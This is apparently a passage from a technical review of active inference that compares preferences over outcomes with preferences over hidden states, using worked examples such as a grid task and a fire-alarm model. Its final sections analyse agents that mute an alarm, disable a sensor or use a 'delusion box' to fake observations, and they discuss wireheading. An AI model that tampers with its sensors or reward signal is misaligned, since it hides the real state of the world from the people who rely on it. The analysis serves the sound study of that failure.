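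In the 2013 model, goals also affect perception. When the agent updates its belief about the present state, the calculation includes the values of the policies available from each state. If the evidence is unclear, the agent leans towards believing that it is in a state from which it can reach its goals. The standard scheme removes this influence.

By 2016, some models defined preferences over outcomes instead of hidden states. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) simulates rats that pause at a fork in a maze and look both ways before choosing. It scores a policy by the pragmatic value of its outcomes plus the information gain, and cites earlier work for the derivation. The information term makes pausing worthwhile, because a simulated rat that is unsure where the food is can spend a step recalling what happened on the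 previous trial. Once the rat has learned the maze, recalling the previous trial provides little information and the pauses stop, as they do in real rats. They return if the food moves. The 2013 score has no term for the information gained by pausing.

The wording changed less than the mathematics. Pezzulo and colleagues still use "goal states" for states where the preferred outcomes are available. Partway through their derivation, they also replace the model's own probability of an outcome with the preferred probability, a kind of step that Champion and colleagues later criticised.

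State preferences remained in use. The 2020 paper by Da Costa and colleagues gives formulas for both versions, and Waldeck uses risk over states in 2026. Readers therefore can't tell from a paper's date which variable its "prior preferences" cover, and have to check.

### Preferences as a description of where a system ends up

The derivation assumed that the agent reaches its preferred distribution, which is close to a definition in the physical version of the theory. A living body exchanges energy and matter with its surroundings but keeps returning to a limited range of conditions. Physicists call this a non-equilibrium steady state. Over a long period, such a system has a stable probability of being in each condition, and it drifts back towards this distribution after a disturbance. Da Costa and colleagues identify the long-run distribution with the agent's preferences. On this reading,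 one could measure a fish's preferences by recording its surroundings for long enough.

The reading also requires a Markov blanket, a boundary through which all influence between the system and its environment passes. The skin is the usual example. Given this boundary and the steady state, the theory holds that the system's most likely courses of action are those that minimise expected free energy.

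*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* uses a related distribution. It starts from the joint probability of everything the agent and its environment will do, given what the agent has sensed and done so far. Fixing a course of action gives the predicted distribution over the environment's paths. The preferred distribution is the average of these predictions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each course of action. Da Costa and colleagues derive from this that the surprise of an action, −ln P(action), equals the risk over external paths plus the ambiguity, so an action is likely if it leads to the kind of future that this agent typically has.

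Their derivation assumes that the environment, described in enough detail, determines everything that the agent senses and does. In a discrete setting, if the external path determines the observations, their entropy given that path is zero, and so is the ambiguity term. Ambiguity becomes positive under a coarser description of the environment, such as Bob's two stomach states. But a coarse description no longer determines what the agent senses, so the assumption fails for exactly the models in which ambiguity matters. A different argument from the physics may still support the term, but this one doesn't carry over directly to a designed POMDP.

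The "states" also differ from those in Bob's model because they are real conditions outside the agent. The 2024 paper warns against confusing them with the agent's representations, which it does not consider. From a claim about the long-run distribution of real stomach states, we can't infer what the first column of Bob's likelihood matrix refers to, or whether he has a column for stomachs.

For a designer, the larger problem is that a system cannot fail to satisfy its preferences in the physical sense. If a faulty wheel makes a warehouse robot circle in a corner for months, its long-run distribution is concentrated on the corner, so in the physical sense it prefers the corner. Its owner, who wants it near the loading bay, would say that it prefers the loading bay but keeps failing to reach it. That description requires a preference distribution that someone can specify before the robot moves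 and then compare with what it does.

The same limitation applies when Da Costa and colleagues claim universality, meaning that any reinforcement learning agent that meets the physical assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some implicit preferences. This may be useful for comparing agents after the fact, since it puts their goals in a common form. It doesn't help anyone choose the goals, because some set of preferences will fit whatever the agent does. To build agents, Da Costa and colleagues have the user write the preferences into the model by hand, which leaves open the engineering question of what to write.

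### Four ways to specify the same goal

Torresan and colleagues say researchers have paid little attention to that question, and they tested four answers to it. Their agents started in the top-left square of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom-right square. The grid had no obstacles, and every move had a predictable result, which the agents had to learn by trial and error. The agents also had no record of their past actions and had to infer them. Each episode lasted five time steps, just long enough for the four moves required. Of the 256 possible policies, six reached the goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

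The preference distributions differed in how concentrated they were and in whether they changed over time. A hard goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents had one distribution for the whole episode, centred on the final square. Others had a different distribution for each time step, which marked out a route through intermediate squares. Torresan and colleagues call this goal shaping.

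The agents with hard goals and a marked route did best. All ten reached the final square in every episode from the eighth onwards. The agents with soft goals and a marked route took longer to learn, and some still failed in several episodes after the main learning phase ended at around episode 17.

Without a marked route, both kinds of agent improved at first and then got much worse at around episode 50. They recovered quickly, and after that, in most episodes, at least 60% of them succeeded. Torresan and colleagues report that agents with soft goals were at the goal 15% of the time, against 14.2% for agents with hard goals. An agent could be at the goal for at most one of the five time steps in an episode. If the percentages count time steps, the maximum was therefore 20%, and the agents succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes. This difference is too small to show that soft goals work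 better in general, since the experiment used ten agents of each kind in a single small grid.

Agents with a marked route settled on one of the six successful policies, so they learned little about the rest of the grid. Agents without one eventually discovered all six paths and learned the effects of their actions more widely. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might make these agents more robust if a path were blocked, but did not test it. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because a designer must already have solved the problem to mark the route, so this option isn't available in tasks where nobody knows the route.

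### Why agents tried policies that fail

The drop at episode 50 is the most informative result because it follows from the risk term itself. By then, the agents knew where their usual policies led but were unsure about policies they had rarely tried. Some of these unfamiliar policies failed to reach the goal but had lower risk than the ones that reached it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a hard goal assigns probability 0.92 to the final square and 0.01 to each of the other eight. If an agent is certain that it will be in a wrong square at some time step, the risk for that step is −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats. If it spreads its forecast evenly over all nine squares, the risk is only 1.91 nats. A familiar policy that passes through three wrong squares and reaches the goal on the fourth and last move has a total risk of 13.9 nats. A policy about which the agent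 knows nothing has a total risk of 7.6 nats over the same four steps.

This is the credit for entropy that made Bob's snack score as well as a meal. Friston and colleagues presented it in 2013 as a reason to keep options open, and a spread-out forecast can mean that many states are within reach. In the grid, it meant only that the agent didn't know what would happen. The formula gives the same credit in both cases. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore, separate from the novelty terms in the score. An agent that tries an unfamiliar policy does learn where it leads, and in some agents the probability of the failing policies began to fall from about episode 160. But the drive is part of the risk term, which is meant to represent the goal, so a low risk doesn't necessarily mean that the agent expects to succeed.

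Marking out a route with hard goals avoids the problem. If each time step has its own preferred square with probability 0.92, a policy that follows the route has a total risk of 0.33 nats, and every uncertain policy has a higher total risk. Soft goals reduce the problem by lowering the penalty for being in a wrong square close to the target.

Two other parts of the scheme limited the damage. Past evidence about which policy the agent was following counted against policies with uncertain results. The agents also chose each move by its total probability across policies, so the six successful policies could together outweigh a failing policy that was more probable than any one of them. Only the agents with hard goals and a marked route clearly identified a successful policy as the best one, but the other groups still often reached the goal. Agents that followed their single most probable policy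 might have done much worse.

Torresan and colleagues compare soft goals to dense rewards in reinforcement learning, and hard goals to sparse rewards. They cite a 2023 proof by Da Costa and others that an agent with preferences derived from rewards can maximise reward by minimising expected free energy, provided it plans recursively.

The experiment does not test whether preferences should be over states or outcomes. The agents observed their location directly and knew it, so the likelihood matrix matched each square with its own observation. Ambiguity was therefore zero, and a preference for being in the bottom-right square was also a preference for its observation. Torresan and colleagues leave the comparison for future work. It requires a model in which several states can produce the same observation, or one state can produce several.

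## When outcome and state preferences can be translated into each other

In the three-by-three grid, every square had its own observation, so a designer who preferred a square also preferred its observation. Most models lack this one-to-one match. Bob, for example, sometimes feels hungry on a full stomach, and a stomach full of water may feel just like one full of food. In models like his, any preference over states still determines a preference over outcomes, though some detail may be lost. But many preferences over outcomes correspond to no preference over states.

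### One divergence, split in two ways

Let C(s) be the preference distribution over states. Suppose that in the preferred future, states produce outcomes as they do in the agent's model, through the likelihood matrix A. The preferred future is then the joint distribution C(o, s) = P(o | s) C(s). The forecast has the same form, Q(o, s | π) = P(o | s) Q(s | π).

The chain rule for KL divergence lets one compare these joint distributions in either order. Starting with the state gives

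KL[Q(o, s | π) ‖ C(o, s)] = KL[Q(s | π) ‖ C(s)]

Nothing else remains, because both distributions have the same likelihood. Starting with the outcome gives

KL[Q(o, s | π) ‖ C(o, s)] = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ C(s | o)]]

The left-hand sides are the same, so

risk over states = risk over outcomes + E[KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ C(s | o)]]

The extra term compares two beliefs about the state. The forecast posterior, Q(s | o, π), is what the agent expects to believe after it follows policy π and receives outcome o. The preferred posterior, C(s | o), is what one would infer from o if states followed the preference distribution.

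Through Bob's likelihood matrix, his earlier preference of 0.8 for a full stomach becomes a preference of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for feeling fed and 0.24 for feeling hungry. In nats, with small rounding differences, his options come out as follows:

| | Risk over outcomes | Extra term | Risk over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.065 | 0.159 | 0.223 |
| Snack | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.223 |
| Sleep | 0.696 | 0.913 | 1.609 |

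If Bob eats, he will be certain that his stomach is full, whether he feels fed or hungry. Under the preferred distribution, the probability of a full stomach is 94.7% if he feels fed and 33.3% if he feels hungry. The corresponding divergences are 0.054 and 1.099 nats. Weighting them by the probabilities that he feels fed (0.9) or hungry (0.1) after eating gives an expected divergence of 0.159 nats.

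The extra term is never negative, so the risk over outcomes can't exceed the risk over states. Both versions of the expected free energy add the same ambiguity to the risk, so the state version is an upper bound on the outcome version. But the gap varies between policies, so we can't tell from the bound alone whether the two versions lead to the same action.

### Treating the extra term as zero

Da Costa and colleagues write the same identity and assume that the extra term is close to zero, which would let a designer replace one risk with the other. They describe the term as a divergence between the "predicted and true posterior". In their formula, the prior over states is the preference distribution, so the "true" posterior is the preferred one. Accurate inference does nothing to bring the agent's beliefs closer to it, though the wording suggests that it would. Bob's inference in the table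 is exact, but the extra term for eating is still more than twice the risk over outcomes.

Applying Bayes' rule to both posteriors shows what the assumption needs:

Q(s | o, π) / C(s | o) = [Q(s | π) / C(s)] × [C(o) / Q(o | π)]

For a given outcome, the last bracket is the same for every state. The posteriors therefore agree only if Q(s | π) / C(s) is also the same for every state that could have produced the outcome. This happens when only one state could have produced it, or when the forecast probabilities of the possible states are in the preferred proportions. In Bob's model, either stomach state can produce either feeling, so the whole forecast would have to match his preferences. Both risks would then be zero, so no approximation would be needed.

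The approximation improves as the senses become more accurate. If 99% of the time Bob felt fed when his stomach was full and hungry when it was empty, the extra term for eating would fall to 0.035 nats, compared with a risk over outcomes of 0.188 nats.

The approximation is least accurate when different states produce the same outcomes. With the earlier preferences over food, water and an empty stomach, the risk over states is 1.946 nats lower for food than for water, but the risk over outcomes is 0.065 nats for both. The approximation drops the term that contains Bob's entire preference for food over water.

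The approximation matters when a designer has preferences over states and uses the outcome formula to pursue them. A designer who enters outcome preferences directly, as SPM users do, gets a well-defined score that isn't an approximation of anything else.

### Which outcome preferences come from state preferences

Written with vectors, the step from states to outcomes is a matrix multiplication:

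C_o = A C_s

Champion and colleagues ask what happens when a designer picks C_o first and tries to work backwards. In their example, the columns of A are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and the designer wants the first outcome with probability 0.8. The inverse of A has columns (3, −2) and (−2, 3), so

C_s = A⁻¹ C_o = (3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2, −2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) = (2, −1)

The numbers 2 and −1 sum to one, but neither can be the probability of a state. Rescaling them doesn't help, because A is invertible and therefore maps only (2, −1) to (0.8, 0.2).

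With a sensor this noisy, no mixture of states would produce the first outcome 80% of the time. If the first state has preferred probability c, the first outcome has preferred probability 0.6c + 0.4(1 − c), or 0.4 + 0.2c, which rises from 0.4 to 0.6 as c goes from 0 to 1. Even a strong state preference of (0.9, 0.1) gives only (0.58, 0.42) over outcomes.

Champion and colleagues also describe this geometrically. All the distributions over two states lie on a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The matrix A maps the end points to its columns and shrinks the segment between them, here to a fifth of its original length. An outcome preference comes from a state preference exactly when it lies on this shorter segment. With more states and outcomes, the outcome preferences that come from state preferences are all the weighted averages of A's columns. If there are three outcomes but only two states,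 these averages form a line segment inside the triangle of all outcome distributions, and a designer who chose three probabilities by hand would almost certainly pick a point off that segment.

Bob's likelihood matrix allows a wider range of outcome preferences. Any preference for feeling fed between 0.2 and 0.9 has a matching state preference, so his original outcome preference of 0.8 corresponds to a preference of 0.857 for a full stomach. If he wanted to feel fed 95% of the time, no state preference would match.

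An agent can still act on an outcome preference that has no equivalent state preference. In the example from Champion and colleagues, the forecast for the first state is 0.105 nats from the outcome preference (0.8, 0.2), and the forecast for the second is 0.382 nats away. The states are equally ambiguous, so the agent chooses the first, as the designer presumably intended. Champion and colleagues stress that the difficulty is in the derivations and that agents with either kind of preference can plan well.

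Preferences over outcomes and states can be inconsistent if a designer sets them separately in the same model. Suppose the preferences are (0.8, 0.2) over outcomes and (0.95, 0.05) over states. For an action that leads to the first state, the risk over states is 0.051 nats and the risk over outcomes is 0.105 nats. The risk over states should be an upper bound on the risk over outcomes, but here it is lower because no joint distribution with likelihood A has both of these preferences.

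This limit became clearer over time. The abstract of the 2024 preprint by Champion and colleagues said without qualification that the agent "cannot have arbitrary prior preferences over observations". The later text says that the restriction applies when a modeller also requires preferences over states.

### Many state preferences, one outcome preference

The opposite failure occurs when different states have the same column in A. If food and water do, a preference of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) over food, water and an empty stomach gives a preference of 0.76 for feeling fed. So does (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which describes an agent that strongly prefers water to food. Someone with only the outcome preference could not tell which agent it came from.

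Different state preferences can give the same outcome preference even when no two columns are identical. Suppose Bob's model has a half-full state in which he feels fed with probability 0.55, midway between 0.9 for full and 0.2 for empty. A firm preference for being half full then gives the same outcome preference as wanting to be full half the time and empty half the time. This happens for at least some state preferences whenever a model has more states than outcomes.

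Champion and colleagues call a likelihood lossless if A is a permutation matrix, meaning that each state produces one outcome of its own with certainty. The two risks are then equal, and a designer may choose any preference over outcomes. For matrices that aren't square, these properties can come apart:

| Likelihood matrix | Are the two risks always equal? | Can the designer choose any outcome preference? | Does the outcome preference determine the state preference? |
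|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each outcome identifies its state, but a state can produce several outcomes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Each state produces one certain outcome, but states share outcomes | No | Yes | No |
| Bob's original two-by-two matrix | No | No | Yes, if a state preference exists |

The third row assumes that every outcome has at least one state that produces it. As an example of the second row, suppose a full stomach makes Bob feel "fed" or "stuffed" with equal probability, and an empty one always makes him feel "hungry". Every feeling now identifies whether his stomach is full or empty, so the forecast and preferred posteriors are both certain and the extra term is zero. But a state preference of (0.8, 0.2) gives a preference of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) over the three feelings, and no state preference could make "fed" more desirable than "stuffed".

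### The unification problem

Researchers write the expected free energy in four standard ways. The earlier sections covered risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, information gain with pragmatic value, and risk over states plus ambiguity. The remaining one consists of an entropy and an expected energy:

G(π) = −H[Q(s | π)] − E[ln C(o, s)]

Here the energy of a state and an outcome is the negative logarithm of their preferred joint probability. If the preferred future shares the likelihood A, then ln C(o, s) = ln P(o | s) + ln C(s), and the score equals risk over states plus ambiguity. For Bob's meal, the entropy is zero and the expected energy is 0.325 + 0.223 = 0.548 nats, which matches the earlier figure.

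Many papers treat these forms as different views of one quantity. Champion and colleagues ask whether any single definition, together with a forecast and a target distribution, yields all four, and they call this the unification problem. With a shared likelihood, the forms line up like this:

outcome risk + ambiguity = information gain form ≤ state risk + ambiguity = entropy and energy form

Their results depend on which side of the inequality one takes as the definition:

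| Form | Starting from outcome risk plus ambiguity | Starting from state risk plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome risk plus ambiguity | Definition | Only a lower bound |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | Equal | Only a lower bound |
| State risk plus ambiguity | Upper bound | Definition |
| Entropy and expected energy | Upper bound | Equal |
| Derivation from a further principle | None so far | Yes |

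Champion and colleagues count an upper bound as a successful recovery and a lower bound as a failure. Minimizing an upper bound limits how large the bounded quantity can be, while minimizing a lower bound does not. Under a stricter standard that required equality, each definition would recover two of the four forms.

The justification in the last row comes from a 2022 textbook by Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. It starts from the same assumption as the derivation by Da Costa and colleagues in the previous section. According to Champion and colleagues, the textbook begins with risk over states plus ambiguity, rewrites the risk as a divergence between joint distributions, then splits off the posterior divergence and drops it. It calls the remainder, which is the outcome version, G. The argument therefore supports the original quantity rather than the smaller one named G.

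A more recent argument also favours preferences over states. *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025) starts from variational free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in perception. It adds a preference prior over future states to the generative model, along with factors called epistemic priors. With suitable epistemic priors, the free energy becomes the average expected free energy of the agent's actions, plus a complexity term and a constant. This gives perception and planning a common objective, and the paper builds a practical algorithm on it. The argument seems weaker as a justification, because someone has to choose the epistemic priors to make the expected free energy appear, which leaves open why an agent should have them.

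The outcome version that much of the field's software computes does not yet have its own derivation that covers noisy observations. It may still be a good objective, but evidence for one version doesn't necessarily apply to the other. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026), which uses the state version, warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

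### Choosing the preferred posterior to close the gap

One way to remove the extra term is to define it away. A designer can specify the outcome preference C(o) and then set the preferred posterior equal to whatever the forecast posterior happens to be:

C(o, s) = C(o) Q(s | o, π)

The posterior divergence is then zero for every policy, and the general score E[ln Q(s | π) − ln C(o, s)] becomes exactly the information gain form. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) uses this definition and calls it "a convention rather than a consequence of the framework". Other papers define expected free energy differently by putting the preference in a different factor of the joint distribution.

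A drawback of this convention is that the preferred joint distribution now depends on the policy, so it is no longer a fixed description of a desirable future, and its likelihood generally differs from A. For example, when Bob feels fed, his stomach should be full of water under the preferred posterior if he drank water, and full of food if he ate. The preferred state is whichever one he chose, so the formula contains no preference between them.

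Wei approaches the same gap as a question of how to make a bound tight. He starts from the general score and allows the preferred posterior C(s | o) to be any distribution. The information gain form is then a lower bound on the score, and the gap is the expected divergence of the forecast posterior from C(s | o). To shrink the gap, he recommends what he calls an aggregate posterior:

C(s | o) ∝ exp(E[ln Q(s | o, π)])

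The average is over the outcomes the agent expects. Wei reaches this formula by swapping the distributions in the divergence, assuming that the two orders have similar solutions. He notes that the result depends on the action sequence being evaluated. For the tightest bound, the agent would have to update the aggregate posterior at each step of its search, so that the posterior ends up matching the best sequence.

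As written, the formula averages over outcomes, so it gives the same distribution whatever the agent observes. If C(s | o) could vary with the outcome, setting it equal to the forecast posterior would reduce the gap to zero. With a single distribution, the gap is at least as large as the information gain, and it cancels the information term in the score. A designer who wants the general score to reward information therefore needs a preferred posterior that depends on what the agent observes.

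### Systems without random fluctuations

Friston and others reply differently, drawing on the physical version of the theory. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) treats an agent as a "particle", a set of internal states together with the sensory and active states through which it interacts with its surroundings. A conservative particle is one whose own states have no random fluctuations. However noisy its surroundings are, its senses respond to them without adding noise.

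For such a system, the paper derives an expected free energy whose risk can be over external paths or over sensory paths. Champion and colleagues accept that all four forms coincide here, because almost no information is lost between the state and the observation. They say the corresponding condition in a discrete model is that the likelihood matrix A is a permutation matrix. The reply is therefore correct but narrow, since a POMDP with such a likelihood isn't really partially observable.

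Partial observability often has nothing to do with noisy nerves, because different states can produce the same observation however reliable the senses are. A driver cannot see round a corner, and a doctor cannot tell from a fever which infection a patient has. Supporters of the assumption could still answer that it is less restrictive than it sounds. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, a related 2022 paper, answers the objection that neurons are noisy by arguing that averages over thousands of neurons are almost free of noise, and it counts people among what it calls precise particles. This may well be true of the body's internal signals, but it would not help the driver see round the corner or the doctor identify the infection.

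*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* also suggests that one can turn a noisy particle into a conservative one by counting the sensory fluctuations as part of the external world. Doing the same in Bob's model removes the ambiguity but doesn't make his preferences over states and outcomes equivalent. His model now has four hidden states, which record both whether his stomach is full and whether he is about to feel fed or hungry. Each state determines the outcome, so the ambiguity is zero. But two of the states lead to feeling fed, so A is still not a permutation matrix. If he eats, the forecast over states is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and the preference is (0.72, 0.08, 0.04, 0.16). The risk over states is 0.223 nats, the risk over outcomes is 0.065 nats, and the gap is exactly what it was before.

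The paper acknowledges that the ambiguity term is redundant for conservative particles, but says that researchers keep it in applications so that an agent will seek out unambiguous situations and behave as a conservative particle would. That is a sensible design goal, but the derivation covers only agents for which the term makes no difference, so it does not justify the term for agents that need it. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) likewise says that the specific form of expected free energy depends on the fluctuations being small. Wei considers it an open question whether real environments satisfy a similar condition, that future actions and observations have matching entropy.

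### Which preference to write down

Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states the safer choice when a model needs both kinds, because any distribution over states is valid and the designer can compute the matching outcome preference from A. They also think preferences over outcomes are often more practical, for the reasons given earlier.

They leave open whether preferences that an agent learns from experience would be compatible with its likelihood matrix. A related problem arises when the agent learns the matrix. Suppose Bob's designer specifies a preference of 0.8 for feeling fed, and Bob then discovers that a full stomach makes him feel fed only 75% of the time. His new matrix allows a preference of at most 0.75, so no preference over states corresponds to the original 0.8. If the designer had specified a state preference instead, it would remain valid, but the resulting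 outcome preference would change every time Bob revised the matrix. A designer who wants the two to stay matched has to choose one to hold fixed and recompute the other as the agent learns.

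## A worked case where the two choose different actions

An agent can choose different actions under the two kinds of preference even when the designer derives one from the other. A fire alarm model with made-up numbers illustrates this.

The hidden state has two factors. There is a fire or there isn't, and the alarm is either working or muted. The agent observes only whether the alarm sounds. It knows that there is a fire and that the alarm works, and it plans one step ahead. "Extinguish" puts the fire out with probability 0.8 and leaves the alarm alone. "Mute" always silences the alarm and leaves the fire burning. The designer wants no fire with probability 0.95 and has no view about the alarm, so the preference divides equally between working and muted:

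| | Fire, working | No fire, working | Fire, muted | No fire, muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alarm sounds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preferred probability of the state | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
| Forecast after extinguishing | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast after muting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives the matching preference over outcomes, in which the alarm sounds with probability 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.475 × 0.1 = 0.07 and stays silent with probability 0.93. The two preferences are therefore compatible.

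Muting makes silence certain, so its risk over outcomes is −ln 0.93, or 0.073 nats. After extinguishing, the alarm sounds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the risk is

0.26 ln(0.26/0.07) + 0.74 ln(0.74/0.93) = 0.341 − 0.169 = 0.172

Over states, muting leads to a state with preferred probability 0.025, so its risk is −ln 0.025, or 3.689. The risk of extinguishing is

0.2 ln(0.2/0.025) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.475) = 0.416 + 0.417 = 0.833

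A working alarm has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats with or without a fire, and a muted one has none. The full scores, where lower is better, are:

| | Extinguish | Mute |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over outcomes | 0.172 | 0.073 |
| Risk over states | 0.833 | 3.689 |
| Ambiguity | 0.325 | 0 |
| G with outcome preferences | 0.497 | 0.073 |
| G with state preferences | 1.158 | 3.689 |

The agent with outcome preferences mutes the alarm, and the agent with state preferences fights the fire. If each takes its best action, the first agent never puts the fire out and always gets silence. The second puts the fire out 80% of the time and gets silence 74% of the time. If they instead choose actions using a softmax with γ = 1, the first chooses to mute the alarm with probability 0.60, and the second chooses to fight the fire with probability 0.93.

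A stronger preference for no fire makes the first agent worse. If the designer raises the preferred probability of no fire to 0.999, the preferred probability of silence rises to about 0.95, and muting's advantage over extinguishing grows from 0.42 to 0.52 nats.

### What minimising an upper bound guarantees

For both actions, the state score is higher than the outcome score, as the chain rule requires. While deriving this bound, Champion and colleagues write that minimising the upper bound "will also minimise" the expected free energy, which at that point they define with outcome preferences. The alarm is a counterexample, because extinguishing has the lower state score but muting has the lower outcome score. The bound guarantees only that the outcome score of extinguishing is no more than 1.158.

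The claim probably seems natural because something close to it holds for perception, where the surprise of an outcome is fixed, so lowering the variational free energy can only bring it closer to that surprise. Here the gap between the two scores is 0.661 nats for extinguishing and 3.616 for muting. The two scores would rank the actions the same way if these gaps differed by less than muting's lead of 0.42 on the outcome score, but they differ by 2.955.

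The gap for muting is so large because the agent would hear silence and still be certain there was a fire, whereas in the preferred future a silent alarm leaves only a 3% chance of fire.

Champion and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they warn that one cannot map directly between the definitions as implemented and ask whether minimising one instead of the other changes behaviour. The worked case doesn't affect their results about which preferences are compatible, but it weakens the claim that the outcome definition "recovers" the state version, if "recovers" means that an agent could use either.

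Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, derives the same inequality and describes it more cautiously. He writes that minimising the outcome side only "tends to" bring preferred outcomes and information gain, because an agent can get more of one by accepting less of the other. Muting, for example, gives up 0.248 nats of information gain and improves the pragmatic value by 0.673 nats.

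### Why muting does not help the agent with state preferences

The agent with state preferences scores muting before it acts. It starts from its current belief that there is a fire, applies the transition matrix for "mute", and forecasts a fire with probability 1. Nothing it expects to hear afterwards can reduce the risk. The agent in the 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues plans in the same way, using what it has observed and done so far to infer future states and observations for each possible sequence of actions.

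This would remain true even if muting would deceive the agent. Suppose the agent would forget having pressed the button, would assume that the alarm worked, and would consider a fire as likely as not. On hearing silence, it would then put the probability of a fire at only 0.1. That later belief doesn't affect the risk, which depends on the agent's present forecast of both the fire and the mistake.

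The protection depends on the agent's model, which here includes a separate state for a muted alarm and correctly represents what the button does. If the fire were the only hidden factor in the model, the agent would have to treat the silence as evidence that the fire was out.

### The ambiguity term favours the muted alarm

In both versions, ambiguity favours muting by 0.325 nats. Da Costa and colleagues (2020) compare minimising ambiguity to switching on a light in the dark, which makes observations both predictable and informative. In the simulations of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the ambiguity term also draws the agent to food locations because it can best resolve its uncertainty about the hidden state there. A muted alarm is more like the blank wall mentioned earlier, which is predictable but uninformative.

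Ambiguity does not cause the reversal, because muting also has the lower risk over outcomes. But it does matter in some similar cases. If extinguishing never failed, its risk over outcomes would be 0.006 nats, below the 0.073 for muting. Ambiguity would raise the score for extinguishing to 0.331, so the agent with outcome preferences would still mute.

The agent with state preferences would also mute the sensor if it could extinguish the fire and mute in a single step. Its risk over states would stay at 0.833 and the ambiguity would fall to zero, so the combined action would score 0.833, which is better than the 1.158 for extinguishing alone. The agent would therefore disable the only sensor that could show whether it had put out the fire. The agent with outcome preferences would be indifferent between this action and muting alone, since both guarantee silence.

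### Delusion boxes

The mute button is a simple version of what Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call a delusion box, a mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. In their model, each action includes a small program that the box runs on the incoming observation. They ask which of four idealised agents would use the box, and answer with arguments that they do not present as full proofs.

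A reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward. It does this once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), and possibly sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. An agent whose goal is a function of its observations uses the box to produce observations that satisfy the goal. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent whose goal is knowledge has a reason not to use the box all the time, because the box hides the environment it is trying to learn about.

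The expected free energy with outcome preferences contains versions of the last three motives. The pragmatic value and the ambiguity both favour muting, and the information gain favours extinguishing. With these numbers, the information gain is too small to change the decision.

A designer who has to use outcome preferences might add a heat sensor that always detects the fire correctly. Muting then scores 3.59 and extinguishing 0.57, so the agent extinguishes the fire. This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the sensor, and Ring and Orseau's box can alter every input. An indicator light that shows whether the alarm works would not be enough. If the designer again derives the outcome preference from the same state preference, muting scores 0.69 and extinguishing 1.07. The agent still mutes the alarm because the designer never expressed a preference for a working one.

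### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an answer to the delusion box that resembles preferences over hidden states. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from variables in the model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from his mental model of them that they are happy.

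In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three on/off variables that follow a nearly regular cycle. The agent observes two of them and gets utility when one of its actions matches the third. It can also overwrite both of its readings. He proves that, once the agent has learned the right model, it does not overwrite them, because doing so would make its later guesses about the third variable less accurate. In a second example, the agent's utility depends on a variable it observes directly, and constant overwriting would reduce its average utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

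This result is stronger than the one for the fire alarm. The agent with state preferences leaves the alarm on because muting it does nothing about the fire. Hibbard's agent has a positive reason to protect its senses because, like Wei's ideal planner, it takes into account how later observations will improve its choices. A basic active inference agent does not, so looking further ahead would not necessarily stop the agent with state preferences from choosing the combined action. Hibbard's reason does not always apply either, since, as he notes, an agent in a deterministic environment no longer needs to keep observing once it has learned an accurate model.

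In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show that an argument like Hibbard's needs a utility function that ignores the condition of the agent's sensors. Expected utility then depends only on the rest of the state, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. They also show that defining utility over states is not sufficient to prevent wireheading, which means manipulating one's own reward signal. A utility function can take the whole state as its input and return whatever reward the corrupted sensor would report, and an agent with that function would corrupt the sensor.

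The equal split between working and muted meets their condition, since the preference for each fire state is the same whether the alarm is working or muted. An agent that maximised the average log-preference would be indifferent between extinguishing the fire and extinguishing it while muting the alarm. The active inference agent prefers to do both, because expected free energy also includes ambiguity. Their result therefore doesn't carry over directly to active inference, even when the preference meets their condition.

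Hibbard's approach also depends on the model being right. In his example, the utility function refers to a variable in the agent's learned model, not to the variable in the environment. His short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates the danger with someone whose model represents a pistol as a hair dryer. He reasonably regards such errors as a much simpler kind of failure than wireheading, but an agent with state preferences is exposed to them.

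### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to run the outcome and state versions on the same task with compatible preferences. Champion and colleagues describe the question as empirical and outside the scope of their paper. Kenny derives a related score without the usual approximations. It equals the risk over states plus the entropy of the forecast outcomes. With the designer's preferences as the target, the score is 1.41 for extinguishing and 3.69 for muting, so it agrees with the standard state version here. He says that only experiments can show whether the extra entropy term is useful.

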